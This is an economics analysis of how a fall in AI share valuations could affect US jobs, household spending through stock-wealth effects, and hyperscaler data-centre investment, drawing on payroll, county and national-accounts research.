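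On this view, a collapse in valuations and rapid automation could happen together, most easily if a price war had ruined the companies that sell AI. This is much less likely if valuations fell because AI didn't work well enough, since employers would then have little to automate with.

Rosalsky had doubts of his own, because companies in a recession have less money to spend on AI, and AI may turn out to be better at helping workers than at replacing them.

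### How many jobs AI has displaced so far

The most detailed US evidence comes from payroll records. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) tracked 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month, from January 2021 to June 2026, at firms that use the payroll company ADP. It ranked occupations by AI exposure, meaning how far language models could automate their tasks, and divided them into five groups.

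They found no sign of widespread job losses. Employment at these firms grew by about 6 percent between November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and June 2026, and by about 4 percent even in the most exposed group.

Employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the others, compared with a shortfall of 15 percent in July 2025. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

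Employers created this gap mainly by hiring fewer young people. The rate at which young workers left exposed jobs fell. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to do tasks for them. Occupations where people mostly use it as an aid did not show the same decline.

Young people in exposed occupations held less than 6 percent of the jobs in the sample, so even if AI caused the entire 21-point difference in growth, the loss would be little more than 1 percent of all the jobs. The true loss is probably smaller, because the difference also grows when people take other work. A graduate who becomes a care worker instead of a junior programmer lowers employment in exposed occupations and raises it in less exposed ones, but is still employed.

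It is also unclear how much of the gap AI caused. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared the most and least exposed occupations again after allowing for other differences between them, using firms with records back to 2018:

| Differences between occupations allowed for | Gap in employment growth, ages 22–25 |
|---|---|
| None | −17.9 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 points |
| Remote work | −15.2 points |
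| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 points |
| All three | −8.0 points, not statistically distinguishable from zero |

Rising interest rates explain almost none of the gap, but education may explain about half. That half could be unrelated to AI, since the pandemic may have left recent graduates less well prepared. But AI is especially good at the kind of knowledge that universities teach, so controlling for education could also hide part of AI's effect.

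The timing is also suggestive. Some decline was to be expected after exposed occupations boomed during the pandemic, but by November 2022 they were already back to roughly their 2018 and 2019 position relative to other occupations, and they kept falling for more than three years.

National data show a much smaller effect. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey, the gap for young workers between 2022 and 2024 was 2.2 points, and the margin of error included zero. The gap in the ADP sample was 13.2 points over a similar period. ADP's clients are larger than the average firm, and their workers are more likely to be in exposed occupations.

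Brynjolfsson and colleagues also discuss other research, which has reached mixed results. Studies in 2025 by Chandar, by Eckhardt and Goldschlag, and by Gimbel and colleagues found no widespread decline in jobs exposed to AI. Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job advertisements and found that the link between AI exposure and employment became much weaker once they accounted for remote work. Hyman and colleagues, however, found tentative signs of more layoffs among exposed graduates in California.

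AI has probably made it harder for some young people to start a career, but nobody has shown that it has raised overall unemployment. The payroll records end more than three months before AI shares peaked, so they cannot show how employers would use AI in a downturn.

### Why employers' stated reasons are weak evidence

Headlines often rely on a simpler measure, the reasons employers give when they announce layoffs. According to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026), Challenger, Gray & Christmas recorded 75,321 announced job cuts in November 2026. Employers attributed 28 percent of them to AI and a third to market and economic conditions.

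The number of job cuts that employers attribute to AI changes much faster than the technology does, so it is not a good measure of what AI can do. AI was the most common reason given for US job cuts for three months in a row up to May, as Revell reported in *AI remains top reason for US job cuts for third straight month* (2026). In November employers blamed it for 20,992 cuts, more than 16 times as many as in October, according to 中财网's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026).

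A few large announcements can produce such a jump. Procter & Gamble said in November that it would cut its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 percent by 2030, partly through automation. That month consumer-products companies announced 16,807 cuts, their highest total since at least 2012. Ohio, where Procter & Gamble has its headquarters, had 15,790 announced cuts. Procter & Gamble's plan probably accounts for much of both figures, and most of the people affected would still have had their jobs in December.

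Employers also have a reason to attribute job cuts to AI, because doing so makes them look efficient to investors, while admitting to weak sales or overhiring makes them look badly run. Often several explanations are true at once. A firm might cut staff because sales are falling, choose the posts that AI can partly cover and use some of the savings to pay for more AI. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) reported a sensible standard from Challenger and the labour-data company Lightcast, which is that a plan that cites AI must name the work that AI changes.

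The count can also be too low, because an employer who quietly stops recruiting graduates announces nothing. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the gap among young workers opened mostly through reduced hiring. Either way, the count is small compared with total layoffs. Employers attributed 142,393 cuts to AI in the first eleven months of 2026, or about 13,000 a month, while well over a million people are laid off nationwide every month.

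### Tests that would tell the explanations apart

Better evidence would come from which jobs disappeared, what happened to output and where employers stopped hiring.

| | Shrinking demand | Automation first | Recession speeds automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs lost | Wherever sales or funding fall | Where AI can do the work, even at growing firms | Widespread at first, then lasting losses where AI can do the work |
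| Output per worker | Weak while sales fall faster than staffing | Rises before any recession | Weak at first, then rises strongly |
| Vacancies | Fall almost everywhere | Fall in white-collar work, hold up elsewhere | Fall almost everywhere, then recover unevenly |
| Share prices | Fall before the job losses | Fall after them | Fall before them |

Comparing job losses by AI exposure may not separate automation from contraction, because many workers whose jobs AI can do would also be exposed to an AI bust. A programmer at an AI start-up does work that AI can do and depends on funding that a crash would cut off, so her layoff would fit all three views. Workers who face only one of these threats make a more useful comparison. If electricians on data-centre sites lost their jobs while claims handlers at insurers with steady sales kept theirs, shrinking demand would be the likely cause. The reverse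 would point to automation. Insurers announced 5,711 job cuts in November 2026, their highest monthly total on record, which is worth watching but is only one month of announcements.

The US economy grew quickly in the third quarter of 2026, while employers added few jobs from September to November. The periods don't match exactly, but output per worker was almost certainly rising, which is consistent with automation. AI is only one possible reason, because new equipment of any kind can raise output per worker, and so can dismissing the least productive staff. Automation would be a more convincing explanation if the increase lasted for years and was largest in the industries that use AI most.

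Vacancies are the quickest of these measures to change, and the evidence so far does not fit Citrini's pattern well. Flight found that there were 11 percent more advertisements for software engineers in February 2026 than a year earlier. But AI makes job advertisements easier to write, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn that employers may now post more jobs they don't seriously intend to fill. Hiring has slowed since 2022 in both the most and the least exposed occupations, so low hiring across the economy after a crash would not prove that the crash caused it. Researchers would need to compare hiring in each occupation with its level before the crash.

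Early data could not rule out the combined account, because in the first months of a recession, job losses from weak demand would look much the same whether or not employers later automated the work. The difference would appear in the recovery, when restaurants and builders started hiring again and data could show whether employers were also refilling the office jobs they had cut.

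## How much households would cut their spending

Two of the three accounts of job losses start with a fall in share prices that makes people spend less. How much less depends on how much wealth they lose and how much they cut spending for each dollar lost, which economists call the marginal propensity to consume out of stock wealth. Recent estimates for the United States run from about 1 to 5 cents per dollar, a wide range when losses could reach tens of trillions of dollars.

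### Who owns the shares

American households hold more of their wealth in stocks than they did before the dot-com crash. Chinn estimated in Econbrowser's *Equities Held by Households, 2000 and Now* (2026) that shares and mutual funds made up 31 percent of household net worth (everything households own minus everything they owe) in the autumn of 2026, compared with 26 percent in 2000. But the value of these holdings had risen less in this boom, by a little over 40 percent after inflation, compared with about 60 percent by the peak in 2000.

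Households in some other rich countries are much less exposed. Shares make up nearly 40 percent of American households' gross wealth (wealth before subtracting debts) and 15 percent of French households', according to *Are stock market valuations fuelling US consumption?* (Bigot and Espic, 2026), a note for the French central bank. Much of the French figure consists of stakes in unlisted companies, often the owner's own business, whose value depends less on the stock market. The same crash would therefore reduce spending far more in the United States than in France.

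Share ownership within the United States is very uneven. Zandi estimates that the top fifth of households own almost 90 percent of shares and mutual funds. RBC Economics, cited by the newsletter Briefs, similarly estimates that wealthy households hold about 87 percent of the value of shares.

These households' share of the country's spending is much less clear. Zandi put the top fifth's share at 60 percent in June 2026, but Michael Pearce of Oxford Economics had put it at 40 percent the previous November (Fortune, 2025). A gap that wide could not have opened in seven months, so the two economists must have measured different things.

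### Why a gain on paper changes spending

Suppose a household's shares rise by $100,000. If it wants the gain to last and expects to earn 3 percent a year after inflation, it can spend an extra $3,000 every year and still have the $100,000. Standard theories of saving predict an effect of roughly this size, 3 cents a year for each dollar of gain.

When share prices rise, a household can spend more without selling any shares. A couple who had been saving $2,000 a month for retirement might decide that $1,750 is enough, which frees $3,000 a year to spend. Bigot and Espic add that wealthier households can borrow more easily and feel less need to save for emergencies. When share prices fall, these effects reverse, and the couple has to save more at the same time as other people do.

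### What happened in US counties

The effect of share prices on spending is hard to study because share prices reflect investors' forecasts. If investors expect a recession, they sell their shares and prices fall. When the recession arrives, people spend less. Spending would then fall after share prices did, even if no shareholder had cut back because of the loss.

Chodorow-Reich, Nenov and Simsek (2021), in *Stock Market Wealth and the Real Economy*, avoided this problem by comparing American counties, which cancels out news that affects all counties alike. Residents of some counties own far more shares relative to local wages than residents of others, so they gain more when the national market rises. If they spend part of the gain, local shops and restaurants should hire more than those elsewhere, but local factories should not, because most of their customers live outside the county.

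The three economists used the dividends on residents' tax returns to estimate how much stock people in each county owned. If shares pay $2 a year for every $100 of value, residents who report $2 million in dividends own about $100 million of shares. The economists corrected for age, because older people tend to own shares with higher dividends, and added an estimate for retirement accounts, which hold about a third of household stock wealth. They left out traditional pensions that promise a set income, because what members are owed doesn't rise and fall directly with the market.

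They then matched this wealth to employers' records, which cover about 95 percent of US jobs, for roughly 2,900 counties over 92 quarters. They compared counties within the same state and quarter, and allowed for differences in local industries and for the possibility that counties with more stock wealth respond differently to house prices, bond prices and national income.

The table gives their estimates seven quarters after a rise in share prices, scaled to a gain equal to one year of local pay. At 2015 levels of share ownership, prices would have to rise about 37 percent to produce a gain that large in a typical county.

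| Industry | Change in employment | Change in total pay |
|---|---|---|
| All industries | +0.8% | +2.2% |
| Shops, restaurants and hotels | +2.0% | +3.2% |
| Farming, mining and manufacturing | −0.1%, not distinguishable from zero | +0.7%, not distinguishable from zero |

The last row is important because factories should have hired more people too if share prices had merely predicted good times or made it cheaper for companies to raise money. Home builders did hire many more workers, while construction unrelated to housing showed no such increase, which fits the idea that local residents were spending their gains.

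The effect on any one place would be modest. In a county where 20,000 workers earn $50,000 each, or $1 billion in total, the estimates imply that a $100 million loss on residents' shares would leave about 15 fewer jobs and $2.2 million less in yearly pay after seven quarters. This assumes that losses reduce jobs and pay by as much as equal gains raise them. Chodorow-Reich and colleagues found that the pay of shop, restaurant and hotel workers responded similarly to gains and losses, but they could measure the response to losses less precisely because share prices rose during nearly 75% of the period they studied.

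Getting from pay to spending takes another step:

response of pay = cents spent per dollar × local multiplier × labour's share of income

Pay in shops, restaurants and hotels responded by 3.23 percent. To convert this into spending, Chodorow-Reich and colleagues divided it by the local multiplier times labour's share, using values of 1.5 and two thirds from earlier research. Those values multiply to one, so the estimate is 3.23 cents of extra spending per dollar of stock wealth. A multiplier of 1.33 and a labour share of 0.6 are also reasonable and would give about 4 cents. The estimated effects on jobs and pay don't depend on this choice, so they are more reliable than the 3-cent estimate.

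Chodorow-Reich and colleagues also estimated how a fall in share prices would affect the whole country if the Federal Reserve did not react. In 2015 Americans' stock wealth was 2.67 times their yearly pay, so a 20 percent fall would have cost them about 53 percent of a year's pay. Multiplying that by 3.23 percent gives a drop in total pay of 1.7 percent within two years. Part of that drop would come from lower hourly wages, and hours worked would fall by 0.7 percent. They call both figures minimums because the county data leave out income lost elsewhere in the country when residents spend less outside their county.

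Under the paper's rule for converting hours into jobs, employment would fall by a little under half a percent, or about 750,000 jobs in today's economy. That doesn't count any damage to investment or credit. The Fed normally cuts interest rates after a large fall in share prices, which would save some of those jobs, but in early December 2026 it was raising them.

The job losses would lag the fall in share prices. In the county data, employment and pay began to change one or two quarters after share prices did and levelled off between the fourth and eighth quarters. People need time to notice their losses and change their spending, so a crash that soon reverses, as in 1987, is unlikely to reduce employment much. The job losses of November 2026 also came too soon after the October peak for this effect to explain much of them. If prices stayed down, the effect would start to show in the first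 half of 2027.

The county evidence has weaknesses too. When Chodorow-Reich and colleagues left out the counties where S&P 500 companies have their headquarters, the response of pay in shops, restaurants and hotels dropped from 3.2 to 2.0 percent, which would imply about 2 cents of spending per dollar of stock wealth. They advise caution about that result because the excluded counties, around 130 of them, hold more than half of all stock wealth and pay, so the remaining sample doesn't represent the country well. Even so, something other than shareholders' spending may explain part of the response in places where large companies are based. The data also end in 2015, before the pandemic and the AI boom.

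Other researchers have found both larger and smaller effects. Dynan and Maki compared American shareholders with other households in 2001 and put the effect at 5 to 15 cents per dollar, but Dynan found weaker effects when she added data up to 2008. Two studies that compared US states found almost no effect from shares. The closest match is a Swedish study by Di Maggio, Kermani and Majlesi, which used records of individuals' wealth and found that the better-off households who own most of the shares spent around 3 cents per dollar.

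### Why concentrated ownership can weaken the response

A family that struggles to pay its bills will spend much of any extra money, while a family with millions in the bank may not change its spending at all. If rich households own most of the wealth, spending should change little, on average, for each dollar of wealth gained or lost.

In *Wealth Heterogeneity and Consumer Spending*, Federal Reserve economists Beach, Gamber and Moran (2025) test this with national data. They start with a simple model in which household spending depends on income and total wealth, including homes as well as shares. For the period from 1964 to 2011, the model estimated that each extra dollar of wealth raised spending by 3.5 cents, and it closely matched actual spending. From 2012 to 2019, Americans were much richer, but they spent about 4.5 percent less than the model predicted.

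When Beach and colleagues let the effect change over time, it fell from 3.3 or 3.4 cents in the 1990s and early 2000s to just under 2.7 cents by about 2016. They then split total wealth into two parts. Households in the top fifth by income changed their yearly spending by only 0.8 cents per dollar of wealth, and everyone else changed theirs by 7.5 cents. The average depends on who owns the wealth:

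average cents = 0.8 × top fifth's share of wealth + 7.5 × everyone else's share

The average falls by 0.67 cents for every 10 percent of the nation's wealth that moves from the lower group to the top fifth. The top fifth's share of wealth rose by about 10 percentage points between 1989 and 2024, and most of the increase came from stocks. That increase is almost exactly enough to explain the decline.

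Rich households can make larger spending cuts than other households even though they cut less for each dollar they lose. In a 30 percent crash, a household with $5 million in shares loses $1.5 million and, at 0.8 cents on the dollar, spends $12,000 less a year. A household with $50,000 in shares loses $15,000 and, at 7.5 cents on the dollar, spends $1,125 less. But if the same $1.5 million loss were spread across a hundred households like the second, they would together spend $112,500 less.

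The figure of about 2.7 cents has since been used in the debate about AI shares, although it measures the effect of different types of wealth combined. Chinn, for example, applied it to a $3 trillion fall in the value of shares and calculated that spending would fall by about $80 billion. But when Beach and colleagues estimated the effect of each type of wealth separately, they found just over 5 cents for property and only slightly more than 1 cent for shares. At 1 cent, the cut in spending would be about $30 billion.

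Part of the difference between property and shares comes from who owns them. If the top fifth own 90 percent of shares, the formula gives about 1.5 cents for shares, well below the average for all wealth. Beach and colleagues think ownership explains almost half of the gap. The rest may reflect the cost of selling each type of asset or how long people expect a gain to last.

This leaves two careful estimates for shares, one of about 1 cent and one of about 3. Differences in share ownership alone can't explain the gap, because the county comparison already gives more weight to people who own more shares. But the two methods have different weaknesses. If the Fed usually cuts interest rates when shares fall and raises them when shares rise, it will offset much of the wealth effect, and national data will understate the effect. Chodorow-Reich and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing counties,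 which all face the same interest rates. Beach and colleagues, however, study spending directly and use more recent data.

### Whether spending now depends more on share prices

Beach and colleagues concluded that swings in share and house prices now affect the economy less than they used to, but several other economists have concluded the opposite.

Bigot and Espic modeled quarterly growth in US consumption using income, government benefits, household borrowing, unemployment and the S&P 500. Their model also assumes that spending tends to return to a normal level relative to income and wealth. Like Beach and colleagues, they separate the wealth of the top fifth from everyone else's. They estimate that rising household wealth accounted for around half of the 2.1 percent growth in consumption in 2025, when tariffs, inflation and political uncertainty should have held spending back. The influence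 of wealth on consumption was close to its level just before the 2008 crisis.

If this is right, rising share prices account for about one percentage point of consumption growth (half of 2.1 percent), or 0.7 points of economic growth. The economy would lose most of that support if prices just stopped rising for a couple of years, and a crash would reduce growth further.

But Bigot and Espic estimated their model on data from 1990 to 2019 and then applied it to 2025, so they assume that people still respond to wealth as they did before the pandemic. Economists now disagree about whether that is true.

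*Downside Risk to the Stock Market and Consumption* (Mitra and Rapach, 2026), a paper for the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, also found that consumption has become more responsive to the stock market. The paper combines data on how much wealth households have, how much of it is in shares and how much their spending changes with each dollar of wealth.

If households' shareholdings grow relative to their spending, the same percentage fall in share prices can cut spending by more, even if households respond less to each dollar they lose. Suppose households own shares worth one year of their spending and spend 3.4 cents less for each dollar they lose. A 10 percent fall in share prices then cuts their spending by 0.34 percent. If their shares later grow to two years of spending while the response drops to 2.6 cents, the same fall cuts spending by 0.52 percent.

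That cannot explain every difference. Ma (2025), writing in Fortune, gave a figure of 5 cents for each dollar of stock wealth, up from less than 2 cents in 2010. That is well above the county estimate, and the rise contradicts Beach and colleagues, who found that the response to each dollar declined over much the same years. If 5 cents were right, a crash three fifths as large as Baker's would cut spending by the same amount, but little of the other recent evidence supports that figure.

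### Furman, Baker and the missing consumption

Furman published his challenge to the conventional estimate, 3 cents of extra yearly spending per dollar of stock gains, on 17 November 2026, and Baker replied the same day. According to Baker, Furman argues that Americans have gained an enormous amount of stock wealth in the past five years, yet consumption is not especially high as a share of output. At 3 cents, every $10 trillion of gains should add $300 billion to yearly spending, or nearly 1 percent of output. Furman cannot find an increase that large, so he prefers an estimate of 1 cent. People who did not spend more when stocks rose would also have less reason to cut back if stocks fell.

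Baker thinks housing costs may account for some of the missing consumption. The national accounts treat buying a home as investment. For an owner's consumption of housing, they count an estimate of what the home would cost to rent, rather than mortgage payments, property tax or insurance. This makes little difference when the costs of owning and renting rise together, but since the pandemic the cost of buying a home has risen about 20 percent more than rents.

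Owners may think of that extra 20 percent as spending, although the official figures don't include it as such. The estimated rent on owner-occupied homes was running at $2,652 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026, and 20 percent of that is $530 billion, or 1.6 percent of output. According to Baker, adding it to consumption would bring the wealth effect considerably closer to 3 cents.

He calls the idea speculative, and it has at least two problems. First, house prices mainly affect recent buyers. Someone who took out a fixed-rate mortgage in 2015 still has the same monthly payment, even if their tax and insurance have gone up, so adding 20 percent for every owner is probably too much. Second, when a buyer pays an extra $100,000 for an existing house, most of the money goes to the seller and doesn't employ people the way $100,000 spent in restaurants does. Even if buyers think of the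 extra money as consumption, fewer people would lose their jobs when buyers stopped spending it.

Baker's point about housing may matter more after a crash. He expects eager buyers of expensive homes to disappear and some owners to sell to cover their losses on shares. House prices would then fall, and homeowners would spend less as a result. Beach and colleagues found that spending responds more to property wealth than to any other type they studied, changing by just over 5 cents for each dollar. At that rate, if a crash in AI shares also took $2 trillion off the value of American homes, the fall in home values alone would reduce yearly spending by about $100 billion, which estimates that count only shares leave out.

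Furman's number could be too low for simpler reasons. Tariffs, inflation and uncertainty could have pushed down consumption as a share of output while rising stock prices pushed it up, leaving it at an ordinary level. Bigot and Espic interpret 2025 in much the same way. Stocks have also risen very fast. The S&P 500 gained about 80 percent between the beginning of 2023 and the end of 2025, and it was still setting records in October 2026. If people take up to two years to adjust their spending, some of the extra spending had not yet happened when Furman looked for it.

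An effect of between 1 and 3 cents seems more likely than either Ma's 5 cents or no effect, but the evidence is too thin to confirm 3 cents or narrow the range much further. Furman's figure matches Beach and colleagues' separate estimate for shares, which used a different method and mostly earlier data. The county study is the best evidence that share prices change spending and jobs at all, but it is old, and one of its checks suggests 2 cents.

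### A 30 percent fall at 3 cents and at 1 cent

Baker's 30 percent fall would erase about $24 trillion of wealth. If households cut their yearly spending by 3 cents for each dollar lost, they would spend $720 billion less, or 2.2 percent of the roughly $33 trillion the US produces each year. At Furman's figure of 1 cent, they would spend $240 billion less, or 0.7 percent of output.

Mitra and Rapach considered falls of 25, 35 and 50 percent in the S&P 500. They count five falls of more than 25 percent since the middle of the twentieth century. They project declines in consumption that are large by historical standards and have "important business-cycle implications". The table applies Baker's and Furman's figures to falls of the same sizes, assuming, as Baker does, that the whole market is worth about $80 trillion.

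| Fall in share prices | Wealth lost | Cut in yearly spending at 3 cents | Cut at 1 cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | $20 trillion | $600 billion (1.8% of output) | $200 billion (0.6%) |
| 30% | $24 trillion | $720 billion (2.2%) | $240 billion (0.7%) |
| 35% | $28 trillion | $840 billion (2.5%) | $280 billion (0.8%) |
| 50% | $40 trillion | $1,200 billion (3.6%) | $400 billion (1.2%) |

These amounts are somewhat too high for American households, because foreigners own part of the market. But they leave out the multiplier and any fall in house prices, which would make them larger.

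The drop in spending depends more on whether households cut 3 cents or 1 cent for each dollar of wealth they lose than on whether AI shares fall by 25 or 50 percent. At 1 cent, a 50 percent fall would reduce spending by less than a 25 percent fall would at 3 cents. The damage would therefore remain quite uncertain even if we could confidently predict how far AI shares will fall.

The effect on growth also depends on how quickly households cut back. Americans' consumption ran at an annual rate of about $22.5 trillion in the third quarter of 2026, so a cut of $720 billion, or 3 cents per dollar of lost wealth, is 3.2 percent of it. With underlying growth of 2.5 percent a year, consumption would shrink by about 0.7 percent if households made the whole cut within one year, but would still grow by about 0.9 percent a year if they spread it evenly over two. If they cut 1 cent per dollar instead,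 consumption would keep growing in both cases. By Okun's law, the lost spending would then add only about a third of a percentage point to unemployment, compared with a little over one point at 3 cents.

Scaled up to a 30 percent fall in share prices, the county estimates imply that the US would lose at least 1.1 million jobs within two years if the Fed did nothing. If households actually cut spending by 1 cent for each dollar of stock wealth they lose, the job losses would be about a third of that. Both figures use the 2015 ratio of stock wealth to pay. Share prices have since risen much faster than wages, so the same percentage fall would now cost households more relative to what they earn.

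In the county data, job losses appear in shops, restaurants, hotels and home building rather than in factories, because factories' customers mostly live outside the county. In a national crash, those customers would lose money too, so factory workers would also lose jobs.

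## How much investment would fall and whose jobs depend on it

Households that lose money on shares cut their spending over a year or two, but companies can stop ordering chips and data centres within weeks. A few very large companies place most of these orders. US job losses would still be smaller than one would expect from the amount of spending cut, because most of the equipment comes from abroad.

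### Why companies build less when share prices fall

A lower share price makes it more expensive to raise money by selling new shares. Suppose a company has 100 million shares worth $100 each and needs $1 billion for a data centre. It can sell 10 million new shares, which gives the buyers 9 percent of the company. If the price drops to $50, it must sell 20 million and give up 17 percent. Lenders also charge more, because the company's value has less far to fall before they lose money.

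News that lowers share prices often also lowers what managers expect a new data centre to earn. If financing costs 10 percent a year, a $1 billion data centre is worth building when managers expect it to earn $120 million a year. If that forecast drops to $90 million, the project is no longer worthwhile, even if financing costs stay the same. Managers may also hold on to cash because they don't know how long the slump will last and a half-built data centre is hard to sell.

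Expected earnings have probably mattered more to this boom than interest rates. When the Federal Reserve began raising rates in 2022, office construction soon fell but data-centre construction kept surging, according to Apollo's *Monetary Policy Transmission Mechanism Not Working for Data Centers*. Investors thought AI would earn more than the higher cost of capital. If they stopped believing that, lower interest rates might do little to revive construction.

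Start-ups, neoclouds and most AI developers spend more than they earn, so a few bad months in the markets can halt their plans. Hyperscalers have mostly paid for data centres out of their own profits, but they have less and less cash to spare. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, found that the combined free cash flow (cash from operations minus capital spending) of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta fell from $209 billion in the year to September 2025 to $62 billion in the year to September 2026. In the third quarter of 2026, it was negative at all of them except Microsoft.

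Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors, "We can fund this plan." He is probably right, since a hyperscaler can always end the shortfall by building less, but building less would eliminate jobs.

### How much companies are spending

Fitzgerald found that the same four companies spent more than $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier. They expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in all of 2026, or about 2.2 percent of US output, up from the roughly $640 billion they expected in January. Fitzgerald thinks their spending is likely to reach $1 trillion in 2027. The Bank for International Settlements has estimated 2026 investment by a wider group of AI companies at $800 billion, according to Econbrowser's *The Sustainability of AI Investment amidst High Interest Rates*.

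These totals include some spending that has nothing to do with AI. Amazon's cloud business accounted for only $51 billion of the $79 billion Amazon spent in the third quarter. Some of the money also pays for data centres in other countries. But *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026) points out that hyperscalers increasingly rent data centres that other companies build, and that capital spending figures can miss these.

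### How much they could cancel

Companies have already signed contracts for much of their future spending. Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle have together committed to spend more than $3 trillion, according to 金融界's *美股科技巨头加码“烧钱”！AI支出承诺超3万亿美元* (2026). But they will pay much of it over many years. Some of Meta's leases run for 30 years, and Alphabet has energy contracts that last until 2054.

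For a near-term crash, the amounts due soon matter more. Sean (2026) collected them in *Purchase Commitments, Explained* from the companies' filings for the end of September. The table compares them with the 2026 spending forecasts that Fitzgerald reports.

| | Forecast capital spending, 2026 | Purchase commitments | Part due soon | Leases not yet begun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | $195–205 billion | $924 billion | $213 billion within 12 months | $131 billion |
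| Meta | $135–145 billion | $455 billion | $121 billion in 2027 | $356 billion |
| Amazon | about $220 billion | $160 billion, for property and equipment only | $64 billion in 2027 | $165 billion |

Amazon's equipment and property contracts for 2027 equal less than a third of what it is spending in 2026, so they appear to leave room for very deep cuts. Alphabet and Meta look much less free to cut, but the companies count their commitments differently. Where a price or quantity can vary, Alphabet reports the most it might owe, while Amazon reports the least. Alphabet's total includes energy and content licences, and Meta's includes computing power that it will rent from other companies, which isn't capital spending. Amazon leaves out ordinary orders that it can generally cancel. Microsoft's latest quarterly filing gives no total.

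Some contracts also let companies withdraw later. *AI军备竞赛成本被低估* (凤凰网, 2026) reports that Meta agreed to rent Hyperion, a huge data centre in Louisiana, for four years from 2029, with options to stay for up to 20. Meta has promised to cover certain losses for the project's bondholders if it leaves early. The builders have to finish Hyperion before Meta can move in, so a contract like this can protect construction jobs for several years even if Meta later regrets signing it.

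After a crash, start-ups and neoclouds would probably cut investment first, even if they had signed contracts, because a contract is worth much less if the buyer runs out of money. Hyperscalers would follow more slowly, starting with orders they could cancel and projects they had not yet begun.

### Why much of the loss would fall abroad

Statisticians calculate a country's output from what people and organisations spend:

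output = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports

The GDP calculation subtracts imports because the other terms include goods made abroad. When an American company buys a $1 million server from Taiwan, investment and imports both rise by $1 million, which leaves US output unchanged. If the company cancels the order, both fall by $1 million and output is again unchanged.

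Suppose a hyperscaler cancels $100 billion of projects, divided in the same proportions as Alphabet's spending on technical infrastructure, which is about 65 percent servers and networking equipment and 35 percent data centres. Spending then falls by $65 billion on equipment and $35 billion on data centres. About 90 percent of high-technology equipment comes from abroad, according to the Federal Reserve economists Fiori, Lipa and Nuenninghoff (2026) in *Technology Shocks, the AI Boom, and the U.S. Current Account*. If building the data centres requires no imports, total imports fall by 90 percent of $65 billion, or $58.5 billion, and US output falls by the remaining $41.5 billion.

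The loss of US output could be smaller than this estimate, because data centres also contain imported cooling and electrical equipment. If that equipment made up a third of their cost, output would fall by only about $30 billion. But the 90 percent import share may be too high, in which case the loss would be larger. It compares all imports of high-technology equipment with all US investment in it, and some of those imports go to consumers or are re-exported.

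The next table applies the $41.5 billion figure to the four companies' expected 2026 spending of about $730 billion. The last column assumes each lost job removes about $200,000 of yearly output, the average per US worker.

| Cut in capital spending | Investment | Imports | US output | Jobs that output supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | −$183 billion | −$107 billion | −$76 billion (0.2%) | 380,000 |
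| 50% | −$365 billion | −$214 billion | −$151 billion (0.5%) | 760,000 |
| 75% | −$547 billion | −$320 billion | −$227 billion (0.7%) | 1.1 million |

If the four companies halved their spending, the direct loss would be serious, but smaller than the $240 billion to $720 billion that households might stop spending after a 30 percent fall in share prices. If the companies had planned to spend $1 trillion in 2027 and instead spent half of what they spent in 2026, output would be about $260 billion, or 0.8 percent, lower than if they had kept to their plans.

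The table counts only direct effects and leaves out smaller AI companies. It also treats all the spending as US spending, which overstates the losses. Okun's law implies a smaller rise in unemployment than the job counts suggest, about 400,000 people for the 50 percent cut. The rise is smaller because employers keep some staff they don't immediately need, and some people who lose their jobs find new ones or stop looking.

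### How much AI investment adds to growth

Investment adds to growth only while it is rising. Suppose an increase in AI investment adds 0.7 percentage points to a year's growth of 2 percent. If companies invest the same amount the next year, growth drops to 1.3 percent. If they cut investment back to where it was before the increase, growth drops to 0.6 percent. The economy would still grow, but with little margin for a fall in household spending.

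Estimates of AI's contribution to US growth vary widely, mainly because they treat imports differently. Jason Furman calculated that technology and software investment accounted for 92 percent of growth in the first half of 2025, without subtracting imports. An economist named Allen, quoted by Fortune (2026), put the contribution of AI-related sectors at only 0.3 percentage points of the 2.5 percent average growth in the first three quarters of 2025.

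Soto and colleagues at the Federal Reserve add up spending on software, data centres, power facilities and computers, then subtract net imports of computers and parts. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) reports their finding that this spending added 0.75 points to annualised GDP growth in the last quarter of 2025, but imports subtracted 0.61, leaving 0.14. In the first quarter of 2026, the contribution after imports was 0.73 points, about a third of all growth.

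James Knightley of ING reached a similar figure over a longer period. In *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?* (2026), he estimated that technology investment accounted for 44 percent of growth in the year to the second quarter of 2026, or 36 percent after subtracting imports. Some of that investment had nothing to do with AI, so he put AI's share of growth at about a third.

Annualised US growth in the third quarter of 2026 was revised up from 3.4 to 4.3 percent, and Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, credited the AI buildout with part of the revision. That figure is misleading on its own because AI-related imports were also larger than first reported, as Menzie Chinn found in Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026). By his measure, these imports subtracted about as much from growth as investment in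 computers and software added.

### What the import calculation leaves out

Investment and imports of equal size can still affect the rest of the economy differently. American builders lose income when a company cancels a data centre, but hardly any Americans do when it cancels an order for servers made in Taiwan. Chinn therefore suspects that the multipliers on both computer investment and imports are small, except for the construction of data centres and power stations.

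A fall in construction is a good reason to expect some damage to the domestic economy, though the damage would probably be limited. Knightley notes that the computers cost much more than the buildings that house them. In an earlier post on Econbrowser, Chinn wrote that adding data-centre construction to his figures through 2025 would not change the overall picture. Power stations and transmission lines would add more construction.

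Software may matter more than either. Soto and colleagues found that software and computers made the largest positive contributions to growth, and spending on software involves few imports. By Knightley's figures, US imports of computer services are only about $19 billion a year. But only part of this spending is at risk, because companies also buy a great deal of software unrelated to AI and would keep buying it after AI shares collapsed.

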